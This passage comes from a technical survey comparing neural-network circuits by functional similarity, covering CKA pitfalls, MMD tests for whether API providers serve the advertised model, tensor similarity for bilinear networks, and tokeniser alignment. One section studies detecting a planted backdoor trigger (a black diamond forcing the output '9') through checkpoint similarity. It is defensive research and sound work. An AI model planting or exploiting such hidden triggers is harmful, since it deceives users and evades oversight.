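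*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. The paper instead studies the squared distance between the two centred kernels, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error depends on the number of inputs and neurons, but the rate at which it shrinks doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space. This pattern held in random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from two macaques. Increasing inputs and neurons together reduced the error more efficiently than increasing only one.

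Centred kernel distance still treats x₁ and −x₁ as identical, but it is sensitive to scale. The functions x₁ and 3x₁ have kernels x₁x₁′ and 9x₁x₁′, so their squared kernel distance is 64, although their CKA is 1. Kernel distance is also easier to use on a large collection of circuits, because we can treat each circuit as a point in space and apply standard clustering methods. These methods are unreliable with CKA because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

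A few outliers can determine a CKA score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a classifier's activations for 10,000 images and shifted some of them in a direction that didn't affect class separation. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to almost 0, although one linear classifier could still label both sets with over 90% accuracy.

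Moving a single point far enough had a similar effect. Their formula implies that if 10,000 outputs are spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving one typical output very far away reduces CKA to about 0.001. In their experiment the point had to move a long way, so ordinary variation between inputs would not lower CKA this much.

Scores can also be misleadingly high. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA scores across all three networks, although their filters were very different. In another experiment, they trained a network to keep its original outputs while giving its first and last layers a high CKA score, which barely reduced its accuracy. The score was high partly because training had moved a group of points from one class away from the rest, much like the shifts in the first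 experiment.

**Small but important directions.** CKA gives the most weight to directions in which the outputs vary most. Suppose one circuit returns (10a, b) and another returns (10a, c), where a, b and c are independent standard normal variables. Their CKA is 0.9999 even though their second outputs are unrelated. If a encodes a sentence's topic and the second output decides between Mary and John, the high score hides the fact that the circuits choose the name independently. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance directions substantially reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations, while CKA barely changed.

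Irrelevant variation can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong random noise, in many extra dimensions, to one of two identical representations. If the shared part has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to at most the order of √(k/P). With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is around 0.1, even though both representations still contain the shared part.

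A common alternative to CKA checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two networks can pass this test because they rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, but still fail a CKA test because the sizes of the distances differ. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out shared local structure. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel also emphasises local structure, but Davari and colleagues warn that it may capture only trivial relationships.

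How we choose the units can also cause disagreement. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that if we sample some units more often than others, CKA converges to the score for a reweighted version of the network, so a larger sample doesn't fix the problem. Ridge regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's, can compensate for some of the reweighting. Recording only the neurons that a circuit search ranked highest would be one such uneven sample.

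### Comparing circuits that ran on different inputs

CKA requires both circuits to run on the same inputs. If two laboratories have run their circuits on separate private prompts from the same distribution, we can instead treat each circuit as a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the circuit's output. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two such distributions.

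Law, Yau and Sejdinovic (2017), in *Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance*, define MMD as the distance between the distributions' average feature vectors. Writing z and z′ for independent pairs from the first circuit, and w and w′ for independent pairs from the second, we get

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two samples. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel. For some kernels, including the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the distributions are the same.

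The kernel has to compare input-output pairs (x, y). If x₁ is a standard normal variable, then x₁ and −x₁ have the same distribution, so no test on outputs alone can distinguish f = x₁ from g = −x₁. The kernel (x₁x₁′)(yy′) on pairs does distinguish them. Its single feature, x₁y, averages 1 for f and −1 for g, so MMD² is 4.

More generally, if we multiply a kernel on inputs by yy′, MMD² equals the kernel distance that the random-feature projections approximate. That distance compares only the average output at each input. Replacing yy′ with a Gaussian kernel on the outputs would also detect differences in the spread of outputs at each input, which matters when a circuit's output is random, as it can be under resample ablation.

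Since sampling noise makes the estimate differ from zero even for identical circuits, we need a permutation test:

1. Calculate MMD² from the two samples.
2. Pool all the input-output pairs and split them at random into groups of the original sizes.
3. Recalculate MMD², and repeat the split perhaps 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of values, counting the original, that are at least as large as the original.

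If 12 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. A small p-value is evidence that the circuits differ, provided the inputs came from the same distribution. If one laboratory used longer prompts, the test could reject because of the prompts alone. A large p-value may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

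With enough data, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. Law and colleagues give the example of measuring equipment that is calibrated slightly differently, and they design alternative tests that ignore certain kinds of symmetric noise. For circuits, it is sensible to report the estimated MMD alongside the p-value.

As with the random-feature projections, using separate inputs adds noise. Suppose two circuits' outputs always differ by 0.1 on the same input, and each circuit's outputs vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 1. With shared inputs, one pair of outputs is enough to measure the difference. With separate inputs, a standard comparison of averages needs about 1,600 outputs from each circuit for an 80% chance of detecting it.

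### An application to language models

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a language model run the model they advertise. A provider might reduce costs by quantising the model (storing its weights with fewer digits), and customers see only the text it returns.

The researchers sampled responses to the same prompts from the published model and from the service. Their kernel scores two responses as 0 if the prompts differ, and otherwise counts the positions where their tokens match. They chose it over a kernel that can detect any difference in distribution, such as one that scores 1 for identical responses and 0 for all others. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so in a small sample that kernel would score almost every pair 0.

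The chosen kernel can give an MMD of zero for two models that never give the same response. Suppose one model replies "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another replies "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. Each word is equally likely at each position in both models, so their MMD is zero.

In simulations with five models, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Its power was much lower for the mildest quantisation, which stores each weight in 16 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts were ordinary text.

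They then compared 13 models with one another, matching characters instead of tokens. The test distinguished every pair in all trials, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Models from the same family were generally closer together than models of the same size.

Finally, they tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven returned text with a different distribution from text generated with the published weights. One service's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't show what caused a difference or whether it made the model worse. On programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

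Later work qualifies these results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that running the same model on different software can produce false positives. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD test needs only text samples, whereas a later test based on token ranks needs logits. Researchers studying a circuit usually have the logits, so they can compare its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled text.

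### Kernels from changes in the weights

Another way to build a Gram matrix is to look at how a network responds when its weights change. The neural tangent kernel takes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the dot product of their gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

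A high value means that a training step that raises the output on x would also tend to raise it on x′.

The tangent kernel can differ between networks that compute the same function. Networks A and C from earlier both compute x₁·x₂, but they would change differently if we trained them further. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the kernel is 0 in A because the two outputs respond to different weights. In C, both outputs respond to the two scaling weights D, and the kernel is 2. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives a similarity of 0 in A and 0.89 in C.

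*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) defines a kernel using random changes to the weights instead of gradients. The method samples many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those that keep the total loss low, and records the loss on each input. The kernel's value for two inputs is the covariance of their losses across the samples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the network probably uses some of the same weights for both inputs.

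Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. They used a separate vocabulary for each operation to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances were close to zero between addition and division problems, but much larger between problems of the same operation. On an image classifier, the kernel grouped 10,000 photographs into categories such as dogs, birds and musical instruments.

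These experiments compare inputs within one model. We could compute a loss kernel for each of two models on the same inputs and compare the matrices with CKA, but the paper doesn't test this. A low score wouldn't necessarily mean that the models compute different functions, since A and C show that models with identical functions can differ in their sensitivity to weights.

### Choosing a measure

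The choice depends mainly on what the circuits have in common:

| Same inputs? | Matching outputs? | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Functional distance | Missing rare inputs |
| Yes | No | Debiased CKA, or centred kernel distance if scale matters | Missing reversed signs and small directions |
| No | Yes | MMD on input-output pairs | Unsuitable kernel or different input distributions |
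| No | No | None of these | – |

In the last case, the first step is to find inputs that both circuits can accept.

A CKA score needs a baseline, just as a functional distance does. Shuffling the order of one circuit's outputs and recalculating the score shows how much similarity would appear by chance. Repeating the calculation without the largest 1% of outputs also helps, since a big change in the score would mean that a few inputs determine the result.

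Davari et al. and Xiong et al. both recommend using more than one measure. One option is orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates or reflects one set of outputs to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It gives a distance of zero between x₁ and −x₁, so it doesn't detect reversed signs. To detect those, we can run the rest of each model and compare the logits of the answers the task depends on.

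## Computing functional similarity exactly from weights

Every measure so far has run the circuits on inputs. For networks built from bilinear layers we can skip that step, because each output is a polynomial in the inputs and the weights determine its coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this to define tensor similarity, a cosine similarity between functions that needs no data. Networks A and B, the first two ways of building x₁·x₂, score exactly 1. However, the measure's guarantee about equal functions holds fully only for a single layer, and it does not apply to commonly used transformers.

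### From a bilinear layer to its coefficients

A bilinear layer computes its k-th output as Σ Dₖₕ(Lₕ·x)(Rₕ·x), where the sum runs over the hidden units h. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, with the coefficient

Tₖᵢⱼ = Σ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

These coefficients form a tensor, a table of numbers that can have any number of indices. This one has three, one more than a matrix. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call the part for one output its interaction matrix, because it lists how strongly each pair of inputs contributes to that output.

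Network A has L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), so its interaction matrix has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. Network B's matrix has a 1 in row 2, column 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrices differ in these two entries, but the networks compute the same function. The entry in row 1, column 2 multiplies x₁x₂ and the entry in row 2, column 1 multiplies x₂x₁, which is the same number, so only the sum of the two entries can affect the output.

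The remedy is to average each matrix with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Pearce and colleagues show that this doesn't change the output for any input. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, where entry (i, j) equals entry (j, i), and an antisymmetric part, where entry (i, j) is the negative of entry (j, i). Averaging removes only the antisymmetric part, which contributes zero on every input because its terms for xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ cancel.

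After this step, A and B both have ½ in the two off-diagonal positions and 0 on the diagonal. Network C, which subtracts two squares, ends up with the same matrix:

| Part of C | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Second unit | −¼, ¼ | ¼, −¼ |
| Sum | 0, ½ | ½, 0 |

Conversely, if two quadratic polynomials agree on all inputs, their coefficients are equal, and so are their symmetric matrices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on polarisation, which generalises this fact to polynomials of any degree. For a single layer, the symmetric tensor therefore identifies the function, regardless of the number or order of the layer's hidden units.

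Biases fit into the same scheme if we append a constant 1 to the input. A unit then computes (L·x + b)(R·x + c), which contains linear and constant terms as well as products of inputs. Without biases, every term is a product of two inputs, so the layer gives the same output for x and −x.

### Why the average needs no data

The functional inner product E[f(x)·g(x)] is the average product of two functions' outputs. Suppose f and g each have one output, with symmetric matrices S and T. Then f(x)g(x) is a sum of terms SᵢⱼTₖₗ·xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. The weights are fixed, so we only need the averages of the products xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ.

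If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, we can compute these averages with Isserlis' theorem, as stated in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025). The average of a product is the number of ways to divide its factors into pairs so that both members of every pair are the same input. Four factors can be paired in three ways. All three count for x₁⁴, so its average is 3. Only one counts for x₁²x₂², so its average is 1, and none counts for x₁³x₂, so its average is 0.

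Adding up the three divisions gives

E[f(x)g(x)] = 2 Σ SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ + tr(S)·tr(T)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term comes from the two divisions that pair each input of f with an input of g. The second comes from the division that pairs the inputs of f with each other and those of g with each other. For A and B, the first term is 2 × (¼ + ¼) = 1 and the second is 0. The inner product is therefore 1, which is the average of x₁²x₂².

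This calculation has no sampling error. A score of exactly 1 is also stronger evidence than a zero distance measured on data, because two polynomials that agree throughout any region with positive volume agree everywhere, including on untested inputs.

### The layer-by-layer recursion

Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. A network with three layers and 128 inputs has degree 8, and its full tensor would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries for each output. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) worked with such a tensor without writing it out. They compared a network with itself, one layer at a time, to find which hidden dimensions mattered, and could remove about 70% of them from a three-layer classifier of house numbers with no loss of accuracy.

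Tensor similarity runs the same procedure on two networks, f and g. At each layer it keeps a Gram matrix G, which here holds the inner products between the outputs of that layer in f and in g:

1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. For the next layer, compute four matrix products: LL = L_f G L_gᵀ, RR = R_f G R_gᵀ, LR = L_f G R_gᵀ and RL = R_f G L_gᵀ.
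3. Multiply LL by RR entry by entry, multiply LR by RL entry by entry, and add the two results.
4. Multiply by D_f on the left and D_gᵀ on the right to get the new G.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer, then add up the diagonal of the last G to get the inner product of f and g.
6. Run the procedure on f with itself and on g with itself, and divide the inner product by the square root of the product of those two results.

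LL and RR compare weights that play the same role in both networks, while LR and RL compare weights with their roles swapped. Adding both takes care of the symmetrisation. For networks with one unit, each matrix product is a single number:

| Pair | LL | RR | LR | RL | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0·0 + 1·1 = 1 |
| A with A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 |
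| B with B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 |
| A with the unit for x₁² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1·0 + 1·0 = 0 |

The similarity of A and B is 1/√(1·1), or 1. C also scores 1 against both, with no padding. The unit that computes x₁² scores 0 against all three, although its raw weights had a cosine similarity of 2/3 with A's.

The computation for each layer grows roughly with the cube of its width, which is practical for large networks. The two networks may have different hidden widths, but their inputs and outputs must correspond entry for entry, because the identity matrix in step 1 matches input 1 of f with input 1 of g. Circuits that start halfway through two separately trained models don't meet this condition.

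### Circuits, slices and differences

Deleting hidden units from a bilinear layer leaves a smaller bilinear layer. The recursion can therefore compare a circuit under zero ablation with the full model, or with another circuit, without running either. For example, keeping only the first unit of C gives (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which has a similarity of 0.71 to the complete network. Mean ablation replaces a unit with a constant, so it requires the appended 1.

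Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add two variations. Slice similarity compares networks on a single output, such as the score for the digit 9, using only that output's part of the tensor. Diff similarity compares a network with the difference between two others. If g is a model before fine-tuning and h is the same model afterwards, h − g is also a polynomial, and its inner product with f is ⟨f, h⟩ − ⟨f, g⟩. This measures how much of what fine-tuning added is also in f.

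The score is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but it can change when the same shift is added to all of them. Here we can remove the shift without running the network, by subtracting the average row of the last layer's D from each of its rows.

### Following a digit through training

The first experiment used SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and a classifier with one bilinear layer of 256 units. The linear layers before and after it can be multiplied into its weights. Training began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit per stage up to 9. Of the three stages that followed, one continued on all ten digits as a control, one removed the 9s so that the network would forget them, and one brought them back.

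Tensor similarity between checkpoints separated the stages with 9s from the stages without them. CKA on the logits and the cosine similarity of the weights showed the same division much more faintly. The division was clearest in the slice for digit 9, which grouped the network that had forgotten the 9s with the networks that had never seen them, and gave this group a similarity near zero to the stages trained on 9s. Continuing to train on the same digits, in the control stage, produced no such division.

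The researchers then trained a second classifier from a different random seed, first on digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and took the difference between the two checkpoints. The first classifier's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s were removed and rose when they were added back. This result is useful because the two networks were trained separately, so their hidden units would not be expected to match.

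### Modular addition

The second network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, so the sum wraps round to 0 after 112. It had one bilinear layer of 64 units and trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has learned the training examples. They eventually represent the numbers as waves of particular frequencies.

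The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks: the untrained network, the network that had memorised its examples, and the final solution. The similarity and the frequencies both kept changing after validation accuracy had reached its maximum, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

The input encoding makes the score harder to interpret, though. The network receives 226 entries, 113 for each number, and exactly one entry in each half equals 1. The product of two different entries in the same half is therefore always zero. Almost half of the coefficients in each interaction matrix multiply such products. These coefficients cannot affect the answer to any of the 12,769 problems, but tensor similarity counts them, so two networks could return identical logits on every valid input and still score below 1. For a task this small, we could avoid this by computing the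 functional distance on every valid input.

### A planted trigger

The third experiment used the backdoor described earlier, in which a small black diamond makes the classifier output "9". The researchers put the diamond on 10% of the training images and compared checkpoints from before and after this change. Their separation score is the average similarity of checkpoints within each period minus the average similarity across the two periods, so a higher score means a clearer difference between the periods.

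| Measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit-9 slice | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images gave by far the clearest signal, but this comparison requires knowing the trigger. Among the measures that don't need the trigger, tensor similarity did best. The slice is more sensitive, but an investigator who didn't know the target would have to check all ten slices. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a network's function, so a score of 0.24 is suspicious only if harmless training on similar data produces a smaller score. The score also doesn't show what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular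 components.

### Checkpoints of a language model

To test deeper networks, the researchers trained a language model with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and about 2.9 million parameters. Softmax is not a polynomial, so they replaced it with bilinear attention, which computes two tables of raw attention scores and multiplies them entry by entry. They trained the model on about 3.9 billion tokens of The Pile, a large collection of English text, and saved 101 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training.

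Tensor similarity divided training into several periods with sharp boundaries. According to the paper, existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to complete common short token sequences kept changing for most of training, which suggests that at least some of the later boundaries reflect real changes but doesn't establish what changed at any one of them.

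### Choosing the distribution without data

Tensor similarity is data-free in that it needs no examples, but it still averages over an input distribution whose components are independent, with zero mean and equal variance. Pixels and tokens don't fit this distribution. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar brightness.

The choice of input distribution can reverse a conclusion. The functions x₁·x₂ and x₁² have a tensor similarity of 0, but their cosine similarity was 0.96 on normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9. Starting the recursion with the inputs' covariance matrix instead of the identity accounts for this correlation and raises the score from 0 to 0.95. The paper's general definition allows other choices of this kind. But estimating a covariance matrix takes data, and the resulting score is specific to that dataset.

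The problem is more serious for a language model, because most vectors drawn from a normal distribution don't correspond to any sequence of tokens. Disagreements on these vectors could dominate the score even if two models treat ordinary English the same way. Including such inputs might help in finding a backdoor, since the trigger could be something no normal user would type, but real sentences are better for testing whether two circuits handle sentences alike.

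Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the input distribution matters on the small task of finding the position of the second-highest of four numbers. For each of nine input distributions, they trained five one-layer networks, saved 14 checkpoints of each network, and compared tensor similarity with the cosine similarity of the outputs on that distribution. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including uniform, two-peaked and correlated inputs.

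It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. The fourth position was then almost never the correct answer, so many weights had little effect on the answers, but tensor similarity still counted them. Real data often has entries that barely vary, such as the corner pixels of centred images, so this exception may be more common in practice than one case in nine.

The eight high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Checkpoints from early and late in training differ a great deal, so almost any reasonable measure would rank those pairs correctly. A high correlation doesn't mean the scores are equal, either. Most of the networks hadn't learned the task. Without biases, they couldn't tell x from −x, even though negating the input turns the second-highest number into the second-lowest. They were right only about half the time on five of the six distributions the paper counts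 as symmetric about zero.

Averaging over a distribution also means that a score close to 1 does not guarantee similar outputs on every input. Only a score of exactly 1 rules out exceptions. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + 0.01·x₃x₄ have a similarity of 0.99995, but they differ by 100 when x₃ and x₄ are both 100.

### Where the calculation departs from the average

The paper defines tensor similarity as the cosine similarity for normal inputs, but the recursion it prints for bilinear layers returns only the first term of the formula, 2 Σ SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ. It leaves out tr(S)·tr(T). This makes no difference for A and B, whose traces are zero. It does for functions that contain squares:

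| f | g | Score from the recursion | Cosine for normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, built as A | x₁x₂, built as B | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| x₁² | x₂² | 0 | 0.33 |

The functions x₁² and x₂² are positively related because neither is ever negative, but the recursion leaves this out. For a single layer without biases, we can correct this using the trace for each output k, which is Σ Dₖₕ(Lₕ·Rₕ). We compute the traces for each network, multiply matching traces and add the products to the inner product. Biases need separate treatment because Isserlis' theorem assumes that every entry is random, and the entry appended for the bias is always 1.

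Even without the correction, the one-layer score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. With more layers, this no longer holds. Take two networks that both compute x₁²x₂²:

- Network M computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second.
- Network N computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in its second.

The first Gram matrix contains the inner products of x₁² with x₁x₂ and of x₂² with x₁x₂, which are both 0. Every product in the second layer then has a factor of zero, so the recursion gives a final inner product of 0, the same score it gives two unrelated functions, even though these two are identical.

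The failure comes from symmetrising each layer separately. The polynomial x₁·x₁·x₂·x₂ has four factors, which we can arrange in 24 orders without changing its value. Layer-by-layer symmetrisation covers only the eight orders reachable by swapping the two factors within a first-layer product or swapping the two products. Turning M into N requires moving a factor from one product to the other, which these swaps cannot do. With three layers there are eight factors, and layer-by-layer symmetrisation covers 128 of their 40,320 orders.

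Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that symmetrising over every order would require building the full tensor and would destroy the layered structure that makes the recursion fast. They present the restriction as a way to compare models with the same structure. But M and N still score 0 when N is given a spare hidden unit with zero weights, which makes their layers equally wide and so gives them the same structure.

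A tensor similarity of exactly 1 between two deep networks still guarantees that their layer-by-layer tensors are proportional, and so are their functions. A low score may mean that the functions differ, or only that the networks group their multiplications differently, because the score depends partly on how each network builds its function.

This affects the language-model result, the only experiment with more than one layer. A sharp boundary between two checkpoints could mark a reorganisation that barely changed the outputs. There is a hint of this in one of the comparison measures, which compared the model's logits directly on normally distributed inputs. It should agree closely with a tensor score based on the same average, yet the paper says the tensor score shows structure that existing measures blur. Differences in the scale of the inputs could also explain the gap. Measuring the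 functional distance between pairs of checkpoints on the same text would show which boundaries involve a change that matters for language.

### The price in architecture

ReLU, softmax and the smooth activation functions in current models are not polynomials, so most state-of-the-art models have no finite tensor of coefficients to compare. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, but argue that bilinear models perform about as well as standard ones and would be worthwhile test beds for interpretability even if they performed worse.

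There is good evidence that bilinear layers perform competitively in MLP blocks. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained otherwise matched transformers to fill in missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity, or average prediction error (lower is better), was 1.648 for the bilinear version, 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU, which many current models use, is a bilinear layer that passes one of its two weighted sums through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying them. Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match a bilinear layer in a small language model, but the two were practically equal after the same training time.

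Other results are less favourable. On SVHN, the networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that adding a nonlinear gate to bilinear layers lowered perplexity by 20 points, from about 61.

There is less evidence for bilinear attention, and it comes mainly from *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026), a forum post by one of the senior researchers behind tensor similarity. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, using either SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers, with and without bilinear attention. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. A model that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss.

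But that model had about 10% more parameters, and at the size of the smallest GPT-2 the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the borrowed training settings favoured softmax attention at that size, and estimates that overall the bilinear versions do between 15% worse and 10% better. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so tensor similarity would not apply to them exactly.

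An existing model can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinear function from its SwiGLU layers during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than a copy trained on the same data without the change. The converted model's attention still used softmax, so the recursion could compare individual MLP layers before and after later fine-tuning, but not the whole model. The converted model also computes a slightly different function from the original, and we would have to run both to measure the difference.

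For ordinary activation functions, the alternatives are approximate. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two layers of identical architecture by the regions of input space where each neuron is active. It finds the best pairing of neurons and averages the distances within the pairs, giving a score between 0 and 1. Because of the pairing, the order of the neurons doesn't affect the score. The metric would still rate A and C as different, because no single neuron in C computes x₁·x₂.

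## Comparing models that use different tokenisers

Tensor similarity and functional distance both need networks whose inputs and outputs correspond entry for entry. Language models from different families usually have different tokenisers, so they turn the same sentence into token sequences of different lengths and return probabilities for different vocabularies. The difference f(x) − g(x) is then undefined, even if both models would continue the sentence with the same word. Comparing the models on text instead of tokens works well for the probability of a particular word or passage, but less well for a whole next-token distribution. Comparing activations usually requires learning a map or a set of features from both models, and this learning can itself create some of the agreement.

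### One sentence, two sequences

*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) lists how six tokenisers encode three words. "Model" is a single token in all six but has a different ID in each. "Watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama.

The next table uses their splits of "watermark" and "paraphrase" in the sentence "The watermark survived the paraphrase", and assumes the other words are single tokens. Each column is the byte where a token starts. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte, and both tokenisers attach a space to the word after it.

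| Starts at byte | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The | waterm | ark | survived | the | par | aphr | – | ase |
| Qwen2.5 | The | watermark | – | survived | the | paraph | – | rase | – |

Pythia's tokeniser splits the sentence into eight tokens and Qwen2.5's splits it into six. The third token is "ark" for Pythia and "survived" for Qwen2.5, so comparing the models at the third token would mean comparing predictions for different parts of the sentence.

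At bytes 0, 3, 13, 22 and 26, both models start a token. They have read exactly the same text at these points, so their predictions are about the same thing. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, give a simple procedure for finding such points:

1. Start at a shared boundary and take one token from each sequence.
2. If one side covers less text, add its next token.
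3. Repeat step 2 until both sides cover the same text, then record the pair as a chunk and start again.

Pythia's tokeniser splits "paraphrase" into "par", "aphr" and "ase", while the other splits it into "paraph" and "rase". To align them, we add the next token to whichever side is shorter until the two sides match. "par" is shorter than "paraph", so we add "aphr" to Pythia's side. Pythia's side is now longer, so we add "rase" to the other, and finally "ase" to Pythia's. The resulting chunk has three tokens on Pythia's side and two on the other. Niu and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every shared boundary.

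In ordinary text, most chunks are a single token in both tokenisers. In *CSD*, Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of 98% of chunks for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and about 90% for Gemma 3 paired with either Qwen3 or Phi-4-mini. Restricting a comparison to shared boundaries therefore discards little text, although the discarded parts are not a random sample.

The amount of context also has to match. A thousand tokens of context contain more text under a tokeniser with longer tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring context in bytes when it tests how much earlier text helps Qwen and Llama models predict a passage. Each scored passage starts at the beginning of a sentence, at a byte where every tokeniser in the study starts a token. Prompts used to compare circuits should also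 end at a natural boundary. If a prompt ends with a space, neither tokeniser can attach that space to the answer as it normally would, which may affect the two models differently.

Chat models add another complication because they wrap messages in special markers that are not part of the text. Yang and colleagues match these markers by role, pairing one model's end-of-text marker with the other's.

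### Prompt pairs of unequal length

Resample ablation copies activations from a second prompt, usually position by position, so researchers choose pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. Prompts that have the same number of tokens under one tokeniser may not under another.

Suppose the second prompt replaces "watermark" with "model". Qwen2.5 splits both prompts into six tokens. Pythia splits the first into eight and the second into seven, so every position after the changed word is off by one. The ablation would then replace the activation for "ark" with the one for "survived", and the activation for "survived" with the one for "the". Pythia's circuit could perform worse only because the ablation put the wrong activations in it.

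We could pair the prompts word by word, using the last token of each word, but this leaves the activation for "waterm" without a replacement. The usual alternative is to use only words that are single tokens under both tokenisers, which makes the positions match but biases the sample.

The bias can be severe for numbers. Llama 3 has a token for each of the 1,100 two- and three-digit numerals, while Qwen3 splits numbers into digits. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 1,100 has an identical token in Qwen3. An arithmetic task restricted to shared tokens could therefore use only single-digit numbers, which would remove most of the difficulty of addition.

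Two models can share most of their vocabulary and still differ on tokens that a task uses often. According to Yang and colleagues, tokens shared with Qwen3 make up 85% of Llama 3.2's vocabulary, but the token "10", which is not shared, appears 1,228 times in the worked solutions to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The shared tokens make up only 36% of Gemma 3's vocabulary, and the missing tokens that occur often in programming tasks contain line breaks and tabs, which matter a great deal in Python.

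The restriction favours short names that are common in English text. This is a concern because the circuits that Makou and colleagues found on common tokens in Pythia-1.4b did worse on rarer ones. Two models' circuits might therefore agree on "Mary" and "John" but differ on names that either tokeniser splits.

It is better to choose words without regard to how either model tokenises them, then report the distance separately for words that are single tokens in both models, in only one, and in neither. If the distance is much larger in the last two groups than in the first, tokenisation probably contributes to it.

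### The probability of a word

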